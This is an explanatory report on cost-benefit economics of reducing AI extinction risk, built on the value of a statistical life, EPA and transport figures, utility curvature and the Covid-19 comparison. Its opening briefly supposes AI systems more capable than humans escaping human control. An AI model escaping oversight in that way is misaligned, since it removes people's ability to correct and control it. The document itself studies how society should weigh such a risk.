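# How much to pay to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe: estimates from the value of a statistical life

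## The question and the quantities it needs

Governments often have to decide how much to spend to make death slightly less likely, for instance when they write rules for road safety or air pollution. They usually use cost-benefit analysis, in which officials put a money value on the lives a rule would save and compare it with the rule's cost. In the 2020s several economists have applied this method to artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI researchers see some chance that advanced AI will kill everyone, either because people use it to make something like a lethal virus or because systems more capable than humans escape human control. The economists want to know how much of its income a society should give up to make that less likely.

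The calculation that made the subject known takes one line. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million or so that US agencies use as the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is the total that a large group of people would pay for small risk reductions that together avert one expected death, and economists infer it from what people pay to avoid small risks in ordinary life. Suppose that AI carries a one-time extinction risk, p, of 1 percent. Each person then faces a 1 percent chance of death, and removing it is worth

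1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person.

The sum is more than the average American produces in a year, which is about $86,000 according to Gilson (2026). In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans recalls that Jones's paper was central to the argument about extinction at a conference on transformative AI held by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

Paying $100,000 can be reasonable even though it is more than a year's income, because income arrives every year and the payment protects all the years a person still has to live. People likewise spend several years' income on a house. Jones considers an American of about 40 with some 40 years left, so $10 million comes to $250,000 for each remaining year. A 1 percent chance of losing 40 years is an average loss of 0.4 years, or nearly five months, and 0.4 times $250,000 is again $100,000.

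People would not have to pay the $100,000 all at once. If the danger comes in the next 10 to 20 years, they could pay $10,000 a year for ten years or $5,000 a year for twenty, which is about 12 or 6 percent of output per person. Jones rounds this to 5 to 10 percent of income a year. The calculation leaves out interest and income growth, so it gives little more than an order of magnitude.

The $100,000 is the most that a person with these values would pay to remove the risk completely, and no safety programme promises that. In slides from August 2025, Jones shows the same arithmetic and marks it as incomplete without an estimate of how well the spending works. Jones also treats the loss of everybody as the sum of the individual losses. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that this may not match what societies have shown they are willing to pay to guard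 against extinction.

Jones supports the arithmetic with a comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk was worth $30,000 per person, or about a third of a year's output per person, which is much more than the country gave up. The episode is evidence that people will accept large losses to avoid deaths. It is weaker evidence for any particular percentage, and Jones does not claim that 4 percent was the right one.

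### Spending, accepting and waiting

Discussions of these numbers tend to mix up three questions. The first is how much to spend on reducing a risk that the world will take anyway. Jones's 2025 paper addresses this question and gives the answer as a percentage of output. It assumes that AI is coming and brings some probability p of catastrophe, and that people choose what share of their income to spend on lowering p. They should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than the consumption they would give up for it.

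Another question is how much risk to accept in return for growth. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), assumes that AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, but with a one-time probability p of killing everyone. In that model, society cannot pay to reduce p. It can only use the technology or do without it, and the answer is an acceptable-risk cutoff, the highest p at which using the technology still raises expected welfare.

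Another question is how long to delay, and the answer is a number of months or years. Here p falls with time because safety research continues during the delay, but the benefits come later and people keep dying of ordinary causes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice with that of a heart patient who could postpone a dangerous operation in the hope of a safer technique, but who might die while waiting. Bostrom also works through a simpler case, in which the only options are to launch at once or never, which belongs with the question of acceptance. A person might rightly prefer a large risk to never launching and still do better by waiting a few years for the risk to fall.

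Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other two. Suppose someone would pay $100,000 to eliminate a 1 percent risk. If AI's benefits are worth $150,000 to that person, the risk is worth taking. If $1,000 would halve the risk, that is also worth spending, because halving the risk is worth $50,000. Whether to wait a year for the same reduction depends on what would be lost by waiting, including the lives AI would have saved. So a person can consistently accept a high risk from AI and be willing to pay a lot to reduce it.

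One policy can bear on two of the questions at once. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies an AI laboratory that needs more computing power for safety research. Taking it from paying customers leaves them with less but does not change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from research on stronger models delays those capabilities. Earlier writers, whom Gan surveys, mostly treated the questions separately.

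### Output, consumption, averages and time

Output per head is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by its population. Consumption per head is the part of this that people use up themselves. Jones puts US consumption per head at $56,000 in 2023, so $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption, or about 116 years of output.

The value of a year of life, v, recurs throughout this literature. It is measured in years of current consumption, so it depends on which consumption figure is used. In the 2023 paper, Jones divided $250,000 by consumption of about $40,000 and got roughly 6. With the newer figure of $56,000, the result is about 4.5. Jones's published results on acceptable risk use 6, and a lower v would make people in those models somewhat more willing to accept risk.

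An expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of losing all 340 million Americans is an expected loss of 3.4 million lives, even though the only possible outcomes are that everyone dies or that no one dies from this cause. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $34 trillion, or $100,000 per American.

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. In the spending model, Jones multiplies a benefit's weight by 0.99 for each year of waiting, so a benefit ten years off keeps 90 percent of its weight and one forty years off keeps 67 percent. Bostrom tries several rates, including 3 percent a year, which leaves a benefit forty years off with about 30 percent of its weight. Bostrom's rate reflects only impatience, and he accounts separately for the chance of dying before the benefit arrives.

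The effect of impatience depends on the question. It lowers the amount worth spending now to avert a disaster ten years away. In Bostrom's model, it lengthens the best delay before launch if AI offers only longer life, because the extra centuries are far off and heavily discounted, while the risk of dying at the launch is near and barely discounted. If AI would also make life much better, impatience can instead shorten the best delay, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

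### Well-being as a function of consumption

Money is a poor measure when the stakes are very large, because an extra $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists therefore convert consumption into well-being with a utility function. Jones uses a standard one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is consumption per head and γ is the curvature, which determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, the natural logarithm of c replaces the fraction, which is undefined. An extra dollar adds well-being in proportion to c^(−γ), so if consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2.

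Jones sets the well-being of the dead at zero. Any other number would work, because only the difference in well-being between the living and the dead matters, and the constant ū sets that difference. The function needs ū because, with γ = 2, the fraction is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. Without a positive ū, every life would rank below death.

To choose ū, Jones sets today's average American consumption at 1 and requires a year of life to be worth six years of it. The value of a year of life is its well-being divided by what one more unit of consumption adds, taken as a ratio to consumption:

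v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

This gives ū = 6 for γ = 1 and ū = 7 for γ = 2. The two versions agree about the present and part company as people grow richer:

| Consumption (today = 1) | Well-being, γ = 1 | Well-being, γ = 2 | Value of a year of life, γ = 1 | Value of a year of life, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 13 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 69 |
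| Without limit | No ceiling | 7.0 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

With γ = 1, every tenfold rise in consumption adds 2.3 units of well-being. With γ = 2, the first tenfold rise adds 0.9, the next adds 0.09, and well-being never exceeds 7, however high consumption rises. Economists call this bounded utility, and it holds in this function whenever γ is above 1.

The ceiling greatly affects how much extinction risk people should accept. A technology might kill everyone at once with probability p and otherwise make everyone ten times richer for good. Using it raises expected well-being if (1 − p) × u(10) is greater than u(1), where u(1) = 6. People should then accept any p up to about 28 percent with γ = 1, but only up to 13 percent with γ = 2. If the technology instead offered unlimited consumption, any risk short of certain death would be acceptable with γ = 1, while the limit with γ = 2 would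 rise only to one in seven, about 14 percent. These cutoffs are a little too high because incomes would have grown somewhat without the technology.

Jones had used the same function before turning to AI. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, an early draft, describes a "Russian roulette" economy in which each round of research either raises consumption by a fraction g or, with a small probability π, kills the researcher. To a first approximation the research is worth doing if

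g > v(c) × π / (1 − π)

For a 10 percent gain and v = 6, the highest acceptable π is about 1.6 percent. Once consumption has doubled, this limit falls to about 1.5 percent with γ = 1 and to under 0.8 percent with γ = 2. With either value of γ, v keeps rising with consumption, so a society eventually becomes rich enough to stop taking the risk. With γ below 1 and ū at zero, v stays constant, so research that was worth the risk remains worth it as consumption grows.

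Jones prefers a γ above 1, partly because macroeconomists commonly use such values and partly because accepting almost certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption seems "unappealing". The second reason is awkward because it uses a judgment about the answer to choose an assumption, when the model is meant to find the answer. The function also gives implausible results at low incomes. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, well-being is negative when consumption is less than a seventh of the American average, around $5,700 a year on Jones's 2023 figure, and billions of people who evidently want to go on living consume less than that. The calibration fits an average American and is not a measure of what lives are worth in poor countries.

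### From asteroids to AI

Economic estimates of the cost of extinction are older than the worry about AI. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner priced an asteroid strike that kills everyone at $600 trillion: six billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at $50,000 each. *The Big One*, a critical review by Parson (2007), explains that Posner reached $50,000 by cutting the usual value of a life a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, for reasons Parson found unpersuasive. As a result, a smaller and likelier asteroid, killing 1.5 billion people at $2 million each, came out five times as costly as the end of humanity. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of asteroid defence. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes Matheny's figure of $16 billion to $32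 billion a year as the spending that ordinary statistical-life values would justify. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, the published version of the Russian roulette paper, brought the value of life into the theory of economic growth. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, the journal version of the 2023 paper, applied it to the risks worth taking for AI, and the spending paper followed in 2025. *The economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner (2025), analyses both how much to spend on safety and whether to accept the risk. It finds that a person free to choose would devote very large sums to safety, and in some cases would rather not develop the technology at all.

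## The value of a statistical life

The $10 million in Jones's calculation is a price for small changes in risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a figure of this kind to assess rules on air and water pollution, and EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page of questions and answers for the public, gives an example. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. If they all get the reduction, then on average one fewer of them will die that year. Together they would pay

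100,000 × $100 = $10 million,

and this total is the value of a statistical life. Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk ($100 ÷ 0.00001) gives the same number.

Nobody in the group knows whose death the money averts, so the VSL is not the worth of a named person. EPA warns that it is not what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. It is also not an amount that anyone would accept in exchange for dying. Most people would refuse any amount, because they could not spend it, but they accept slightly more dangerous work for slightly higher pay.

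In 2010 EPA proposed dropping the name "value of a statistical life" because it thought the name made the agency sound like a mugger demanding "your money or your life". It preferred "value of mortality risk", measured in "micro-risks", each a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million equals $10 per micro-risk. A 1 percent risk of extinction is 10,000 micro-risks for each person, which at $10 each comes to $100,000, the same as Jones's figure. But EPA's rules typically change a person's risk by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, and the $10 price may not hold for much larger risks.

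### Estimates from pay and from surveys

People seldom buy safety by itself, so economists study choices in which safety is one of several factors. Most of them look at pay. Suppose a job pays $1,000 a year more than similar work and kills one more worker in 10,000 each year. Workers who take the job accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so their VSL is $10 million. This measures willingness to accept rather than willingness to pay, but for very small risks the two should be close in theory.

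Jobs that differ only in danger are hard to find. *As the VSL Turns* (Kysar 2011) describes how researchers use large datasets on jobs and accidents, and control for education, sector, region and other things that affect pay. If dangerous jobs are also dirty or noisy, and the data do not record this, the estimate includes extra pay for dirt and noise as well as for danger. Economists also study purchases of smoke detectors, safer cars and bicycle helmets. Others survey people about what they would pay for a smaller risk, a method called contingent valuation.

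All of these methods have biases, some upward and some downward. Random errors in the accident data weaken the measured link between danger and pay, which tends to make the estimate too low. People who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs, so their extra pay may be less than an average person would want. Survey respondents may overstate what they would pay because they don't have to hand over the money. If researchers mostly publish the studies that find a clear premium for danger, the published average will be too high.

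The American figure comes from old studies that disagree widely. EPA's (2024) guidelines for analysts list 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, 21 from labour markets and five from surveys. In 2022 dollars, they range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. Two of them, $5.6 million and $16.4 million, come from work by Moore and Viscusi in 1988. The labour-market estimates average $11.7 million and the survey estimates $6.2 million. EPA fits a probability distribution to all 26 and uses its mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. EPA says that the wage data may contain considerable measurement error and that the studies may reflect outdated preferences and incomes.

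There is much more evidence now. In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) cite a 2025 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that covers 277 studies from 49 countries. They argue that the remaining uncertainty is well within tolerable limits for public policy. That may be right for choosing between two pollution rules, but in the AI calculation the VSL multiplies everything else, so halving it halves the value of removing the risk. Jones allows for this by trying values from $5 million to $15 million, which is half to one and a half times the baseline. Only 14 of EPA's 26 estimates fall in that range.

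A price derived from accidents at work may also not fit an extinction risk. EPA lists eight features that affect how people perceive a risk, including whether it is voluntary, ordinary, natural, old and controllable. A roofer's risk of falling is fairly voluntary and familiar, while the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is involuntary, catastrophic, man-made and new. People might pay more to avoid a risk like that, but according to EPA, researchers disagree on how much these features change the value of safety, and even on whether they raise or lower it. EPA's scientific advisers supported adjusting the value only for the timing of a risk. So $10 million is a default for AI, because nobody has measured the real figure.

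### Official figures and the dispute of 2026

The Department of Transportation has the highest official figure in the United States. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for the base year 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has raised it every year since for inflation and growth in real incomes. In 2022 dollars, the department's figure is $12.5 million, compared with EPA's $10.7 million.

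EPA's figure used to be higher than the Department of Transportation's. In 2009, EPA used nearly $7.9 million and the Department of Transportation used $6.0 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. The Department of Transportation then overhauled its guidance in 2013, while EPA kept its old studies. In Canada, economists recommended in 2009 a central value of about 6.5 million Canadian dollars for government programmes, which was the average of the Canadian studies and close to the American transport figure for that year.

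In January 2026, EPA stopped applying its value of a statistical life to the benefits that had mattered most in its air rules, those from lower levels of ozone and fine particles. In an analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from reducing these pollutants, though it would still count tons of emissions. The agency argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". Among other things, it objected to using one national average for the benefit of each ton, and it considered the health effects of low concentrations too uncertain.

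EPA lists the valuation of deaths among its uncertainties, but most of its argument is about how many deaths pollution causes, and it did not replace the old VSL with a new one. In Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), a spokesperson denied that leaving out the money value meant ignoring people's health. The agency also told Axios that it would resume including it once its models were rigorous enough.

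Hubbell and Krupnick, who work at the research institute Resources for the Future, reply that EPA's estimates have included uncertainty ranges for decades. They add that the agency still publishes the costs of its rules, though those are uncertain too. Hubbell is not neutral, since he led the EPA team that built its software for estimating health benefits. But their objection about costs is a good one, because a cost in dollars is hard to compare with a benefit in tons.

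Hubbell and two co-authors later estimated the deaths and illness that will follow from the repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants, in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026). They value this harm at more than twice the savings that EPA expects from the repeal. An analysis that counted only the savings would make the repeal look like a clear gain.

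EPA's objection applies even more strongly to putting a monetary value on extinction risk, because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, whereas epidemiologists have observed many people breathing polluted air. But leaving the risk out of the calculation has the same effect as assuming it is zero.

### Income and age

Richer people pay more for safety, and the models of AI risk depend on how much more. Economists measure this with the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. To value future benefits, when people will be richer, EPA has used elasticities of 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0.

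The utility function in Jones's models implies higher numbers. There, the dollar value of a year of life rises with consumption at an elasticity of

γ + 1/v,

which is about 1.2 when γ is 1 and v is 6, and about 2.2 when γ is 2. If consumption doubles and income rises in step with it, a VSL of $10 million grows as follows:

| Assumption | VSL after consumption doubles |
|---|---|
| EPA, elasticity 0.08 | $10.6 million |
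| EPA, elasticity 0.40 | $13.2 million |
| EPA, elasticity 1.0 | $20 million |
| Jones, γ = 1 | $22 million |
| Jones, γ = 2 | $43 million |

This difference matters for one of Jones's main results, that people become less willing to gamble with their lives as they grow richer. The result requires v, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, to rise with consumption, which happens only if the elasticity is above 1. When consumption doubles, v stays at 6 if the elasticity is 1 and falls to about 4 if it is 0.40. EPA's range comes from comparing richer and poorer people at a single date, which may be a poor guide to what happens when a whole society grows richer. But the range does not support the steep rise assumed in Jones's models for γ = 2.

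EPA's scientific advisers supported adjusting the value of a statistical life for income growth over time, but not for income differences between people at the same time. Each death averted therefore has the same value whether a rule protects poor or rich Americans. This is partly a judgment about fairness, since poor people would on average pay less for the same reduction in risk. The gap in what people can pay is far wider between countries.

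The evidence does not show that the VSL falls with age in proportion to the years a person has left. If it did, and each year were worth $250,000, a person with 40 years left would have a VSL of $10 million and a person with ten years left would have one of $2.5 million. Among the studies that EPA reviews, several wage studies find that the VSL peaks around middle age and then falls, others find no clear relation, and a few find that willingness to pay increases with age. Some surveys find a decline among the oldest respondents. One possible reason that the VSL does not fall in proportion to the years left is that people value each remaining year more when they have few.

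American agencies therefore mostly ignore age. Circular A-4, the White House's instructions to them, says the VSL should not vary with age, according to the Congressional Research Service. The circular also suggests that agencies consider showing results per year of life, with a higher value per year for older people. Jones's models rely on dividing the VSL by remaining life expectancy, which EPA does not recommend because it assumes that every year has the same value.

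### From dollars to years of consumption

Jones's models measure everything relative to consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. That is far more than the 40 more years an average 40-year-old American expects to live, because a payment for safety comes out of the least valuable part of consumption, while death takes away all of it. If Jones had used the Department of Transportation's 2023 figure of $13.2 million, the ratio would have been about 236.

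The spending model places the danger at the end of a ten-year period, when the same person will have 30 years left, so Jones reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million. This reduction and discounting lower the ratio from 180 to about 120.

The models of how much risk to accept use v, the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption. Jones sets v at 6 by spreading the $10 million evenly over 40 years and assuming consumption of $40,000 a year, not $56,000. At $40,000, a remaining life would be worth 250 years of consumption instead of 180.

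Spreading the sum evenly also assumes that people care as much about a year of life four decades from now as about next year. If they discount later years by 1 percent a year, the same $10 million implies about $305,000 for each year, and v is 7.6 using the lower consumption figure. At a 3 percent discount rate, v is nearly 11. A higher v makes people less willing to accept risk in return for growth. The usual value of 6 is in the middle of a wide range.

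### The comparison with Covid-19

The VSL suggests that people should give up a large part of their income to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Because readers may doubt that any society would do so, Jones cites the pandemic, when society lost 4 percent of output while facing a mortality risk of 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe in the next decade at least that high, and Jones infers that spending on a similar scale could be worthwhile.

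*Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020), written in the first months of the pandemic, gives a much larger figure than 4 percent. It estimates that a society that adds up everyone's well-being would give up 28 percent of one year's consumption to avoid all the deaths, assuming an average mortality rate of 0.44 percent. The estimate rises to 41 percent with a mortality rate of 0.81 percent, which a prominent study had projected. Jones's later paper describes the 28 percent as a share of GDP, which is a larger sum because consumption is only part of output.

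Even these answers are lower than simple VSL arithmetic would give. Multiplying 0.44 percent by 180 years of consumption gives 79 percent of a year's consumption, nearly three times what Hall and colleagues found. Two differences can explain much of the gap. Covid-19 mostly killed older people, who had fewer years left than the 40-year-old on whom the figure of 180 is based, and each further sacrifice hurts more when people have already given up a quarter of their consumption. Only the second difference would apply to extinction, which would kill the young as well.

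The loss of 4 percent is harder to interpret, but it looks low as a price. It was about $3,400 per person at recent levels of output. Dividing this by 0.3 percent gives a VSL of about $1.1 million, roughly a ninth of the figure Jones uses. At this lower VSL, removing a 1 percent risk would be worth about 13 percent of one year's output, or 1.3 percent a year for ten years. Jones's VSL gives about 12 percent a year over the same period.

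But the 4 percent of output that the country lost bought a reduction in deaths, and the size of that reduction depends on how many people would have died if everyone had carried on as usual. The 0.3 percent figure is instead close to the share of Americans who died despite the precautions. Jones puts those deaths at 1.3 million, which is nearly 0.4 percent of the population. The more deaths the precautions averted, the less the country paid for each.

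Not all of the output was lost in exchange for safety, either. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones (2020) compared deaths and economic losses across countries, American states and cities, and found that places with larger losses did not consistently have fewer deaths. Germany, Norway, Japan and South Korea had few deaths and small losses. New York City, Lombardy, Madrid and the United Kingdom had many deaths and large losses, which they attribute to some mixture of bad luck and policy mistakes. California had few deaths and large losses, while Sweden had many deaths and small losses.

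Jones doubts that the 4 percent was optimal, and notes that the pandemic was short, while spending on AI safety might have to last a decade or more. Americans also gave up output when people were already dying of Covid-19, whereas they would have to spend money on AI safety before any deaths from an AI catastrophe.

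## Why willingness to pay does not rise in proportion to the risk

At a VSL of $10 million, eliminating a typical risk in the wage studies, around 1 in 10,000 a year, is worth $1,000, and most Americans could pay that without living very differently. If willingness to pay rose in proportion to the risk, eliminating a 10 percent risk, which is a thousand times as large, would be worth $1 million, and eliminating a 50 percent risk would be worth $5 million. But a 40-year-old American who consumes $56,000 a year will consume about $2.2 million over the next 40 years, the rest of their expected life. Paying $1 million would take nearly half of that, and nobody on an average income could pay $5 million.

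In an example from *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996), a community of 1,000 people near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to eliminate a tenth of an expected death. Each person faces a risk of 1 in 10,000 and pays $1,000. A single person who faced the whole 10 percent risk would be unlikely to spend $1 million to remove it. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the high-payment effect. People grow poorer as they buy more safety, so each further dollar they spend reduces their well-being by more. A large extinction risk puts everyone in that single person's position, with no wider community to share the cost.

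### A worked example

Jones's utility function shows how large the effect is. With γ = 2 and v = 6, well-being in a year is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where today's consumption is 1, so a year of life now has a well-being of 6 and death has a well-being of zero. Suppose that people face an immediate one-time risk p of dying and that consumption will not grow. If they do nothing, their expected well-being is 6(1 − p) for each year they would have lived. If they give up a share s of their consumption for the rest of their lives and the risk disappears, they get 7 − 1/(1 − s) each year for certain. The most they would pay is the s that makes the two equal:

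7 − 1/(1 − s) = 6(1 − p)

1/(1 − s) = 1 + 6p

s = 6p / (1 + 6p)

The number of years left cancels out because the payment and the benefit both last as long as the person lives. Simple multiplication gives 6p, which is 1 + 6p times the true limit.

| Risk removed | Share of consumption, by multiplication | Share people would really give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% |
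| 10% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% |
| 100% | 600% | 86% |

The two columns agree at the levels of risk found in wage studies. At a risk of 10 percent, multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk gives an amount that people could afford but would be unwilling to pay. Above a risk of one in six, the result exceeds their total consumption. Even to escape certain death, people in this example would give up only six-sevenths of their consumption, because the utility function ranks living on less than the remaining seventh as worse than dying.

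That last limit assumes that a person can be too poor for life to be worth living. Linnerooth (1982) points out in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?* that willingness to pay to avoid certain death is finite only if this is true. Someone who would rather live than die, however deep in debt, would promise any sum, though they could hand over only what they owned or could borrow.

### People who are likely to die anyway

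Willingness to pay depends on how much danger a person is in to begin with, as well as on the size of the reduction in risk. Weinstein, Shepard and Pliskin (1980), in *The Economic Value of Changing Mortality Probabilities*, concluded from this that "there is no unique value per life saved".

The standard model behind this result goes back to Jacques Drèze in 1962 and to Jones-Lee (1974), in *The Value of Changes in the Probability of Death or Injury*. A person has wealth w and gets well-being a(w) from it if alive and d(w) if dead, for instance from knowing that it will go to their children. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, give the price of a small reduction in risk, which in this report's notation is

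VSL = [a(w) − d(w)] / [(1 − p) × a′(w) + p × d′(w)]

The VSL is what a person loses by dying, divided by the expected well-being from one more dollar. If money is worthless to the dead, that expected well-being falls in proportion to the chance of survival. The VSL is therefore twice as high for someone with a 50 percent risk of dying as for someone in no danger, and ten times as high at 90 percent. Pratt and Zeckhauser named this the dead-anyway effect. A person with a fatal disease may sensibly spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure, since the money will probably be of no use otherwise.

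In the worked example, people would give up 5.7 percent of their consumption to cut a risk from 1 percent to zero. They would give up 10.5 percent to cut it from 50 to 49 percent, and 35 percent to cut it from 90 to 89 percent.

In a Russian roulette problem from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people see less value in reducing the bullets in a six-chamber gun from four to three than from one to none. Pratt and Zeckhauser reply that a rational person should pay more to go from four bullets to three. With the function used here, that person would give up two-thirds of their consumption to remove one of four bullets and half of it to remove the only one.

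The high-payment effect and the dead-anyway effect change willingness to pay in opposite directions, and either can be larger. Pratt and Zeckhauser hold the expected number of deaths fixed and vary how many people share the danger. In their example, a small group would pay more in total than a large one for a measure that removes a tenth of the risk. For a measure that removes a quarter, the small group would pay less in total, because each member would have to give up so much money.

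Some evidence suggests that people in danger value safety more. In *Health Risk and the Value of Life*, Lakdawalla and Reif (2023) applied a model of this kind to data on illness, deaths and medical spending. They found that sick adults would pay more than twice as much as healthy ones to reduce their risk of dying, per quality-adjusted year of life gained.

The dead-anyway effect is a reason not to be fatalistic about AI. Someone who puts the extinction risk at 50 percent has at least as much reason to pay for a one-percentage-point reduction as someone who puts it at 1 percent, provided the money buys the same reduction. How much more reason they have depends on when the danger comes. In the worked example the risk is immediate, so money that people keep is wasted if they die. In Jones's spending model the danger comes at the end of a decade, and people enjoy whatever they have not spent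 on safety before they know whether they will survive. That money has its full value to them, so the dead-anyway effect disappears.

The effect also depends on whether people can buy annuities or life insurance, which let them move money between the case where they live and the case where they die. According to *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002), the usual explanation assumes they cannot. For ordinary deaths, this seriously qualifies the explanation, as does people's wish to leave something to their children. But if everyone dies at once, there are no heirs or insurers, so the simple assumption that money is worthless to the dead fits extinction better than it fits individual deaths.

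Linnerooth doubts that governments should follow the dead-anyway effect when they spend public money, and so do Pratt and Zeckhauser. A dollar may be worth little to a dying patient, but it could pay for a school or save somebody else. Pratt and Zeckhauser would therefore correct for the effect and spend as people would have agreed to before they knew who would be in danger. This objection has little force for extinction, because if everyone faces the same immediate risk and has the same wealth, nobody else has a better use for the dollar and the correction makes no difference.

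### Being paid to bear the risk

The example can be turned round to ask how much people would have to receive before they accepted a risk that they do not now face. Their consumption would have to rise for good to the level c at which

(1 − p) × (7 − 1/c) = 6

c = (1 − p) / (1 − 7p)

To accept a 1 percent risk, people need about 6.5 percent more consumption for life (c = 1.065). For a 10 percent risk, they need three times their current consumption. At a risk of one in seven, the denominator reaches zero, and no amount of consumption is enough. Jones's model of growth gives the same limit for a technology offering unlimited consumption.

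Both answers depend on the curvature, but the compensation depends on it far more:

| Risk | Share given up to remove it, γ = 1 | Share given up to remove it, γ = 2 | Consumption needed to accept it (today = 1), γ = 1 | Consumption needed to accept it (today = 1), γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 26% | 23% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 45% | 37.5% | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 95% | 75% | 403 | No amount |

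Hammitt and Treich prove that, in the standard model, each extra point of risk removed adds less than the last to what people would pay, while each extra point imposed adds more to what they would demand in compensation. Linnerooth (1975), in *A Critique of Recent Modelling Efforts*, describes the same pattern in early models of the value of life, where finite sums compensate for small risks but the sum required grows without limit as death becomes certain.

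A life does not have infinite value just because no sum of money would compensate someone for a large enough risk of death. The philosopher John Broome compared the problem with paying people in roses. Perhaps no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, but nobody would infer that a fine day is infinitely valuable. Linnerooth thinks the comparison is incomplete because a rose is worth as much in the rain as in the sun, while money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. The table reflects both the limit on what money can add to well-being and the chance of not living to spend it. When γ = 1, well-being has no ceiling, so some sum is enough unless death is certain. When γ = 2, well-being has a ceiling, so no sum is enough once the risk of death reaches one in seven.

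The choice between willingness to pay and willingness to accept is partly a choice about rights. An analyst who asks what people would pay to be rid of a risk treats whoever creates it as entitled to do so, while one who asks what people would accept to bear it treats them as having a right not to be exposed. For a risk of 1 in 10,000 the choice hardly matters, since both measures are 0.06 percent of consumption. For a risk of 10 percent, willingness to pay is 37.5 percent of consumption and willingness to accept is 200 percent.

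Suppose AI would double everyone's consumption but carry a 10 percent risk of killing everyone. People would need a gain of 200 percent to make up for that risk, so a gain of 100 percent would leave them worse off, lowering their expected well-being from 6 to 5.85. An analyst who priced the risk at 37.5 percent of consumption, the most that people would give up to avoid it, would approve because the gain is larger. This is a mistake because an extra dollar of income raises well-being by less than losing a dollar lowers it.

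Willingness to pay is the right measure for deciding how much to spend on a danger the world will face anyway, such as an asteroid. Willingness to accept is easier to defend for the decision to create a danger. Companies would be imposing the risk from AI, mostly on people who never agreed to it. Linnerooth makes a similar distinction between taking away someone's chance of survival and failing to improve it. Her example is that the US Supreme Court requires individual consideration in death penalty cases, while the Constitution does not guarantee that the government will pay to keep a haemophiliac alive. Economics can't settle whether people have a right to be free of the risk or companies have a right to impose it, but at high risks the answer determines the estimate.

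### Simple multiplication at the risks discussed for AI

How far off multiplication is depends on the size of the payment compared with the income it comes from, and therefore on how long people have to pay. When γ is 2 there is a simple rule. If multiplication gives a payment equal to a share m of each year's consumption, the most people would really pay is m / (1 + m). Applied to a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $56,000, and leaving out interest and growth, the rule gives these totals per person:

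| Risk removed | By multiplication | Limit if paid over 40 years | Limit if paid over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $96,000 | $85,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $410,000 | $260,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $690,000 | $360,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.5 million | $500,000 |

If people had to pay out of a single year's consumption, they would pay at most about $36,000 to remove a 1 percent risk. For Covid-19, the same rule lowers the estimate from 79 percent of a year's consumption, the figure obtained by multiplication, to 44 percent, before adjusting for the age of those who died.

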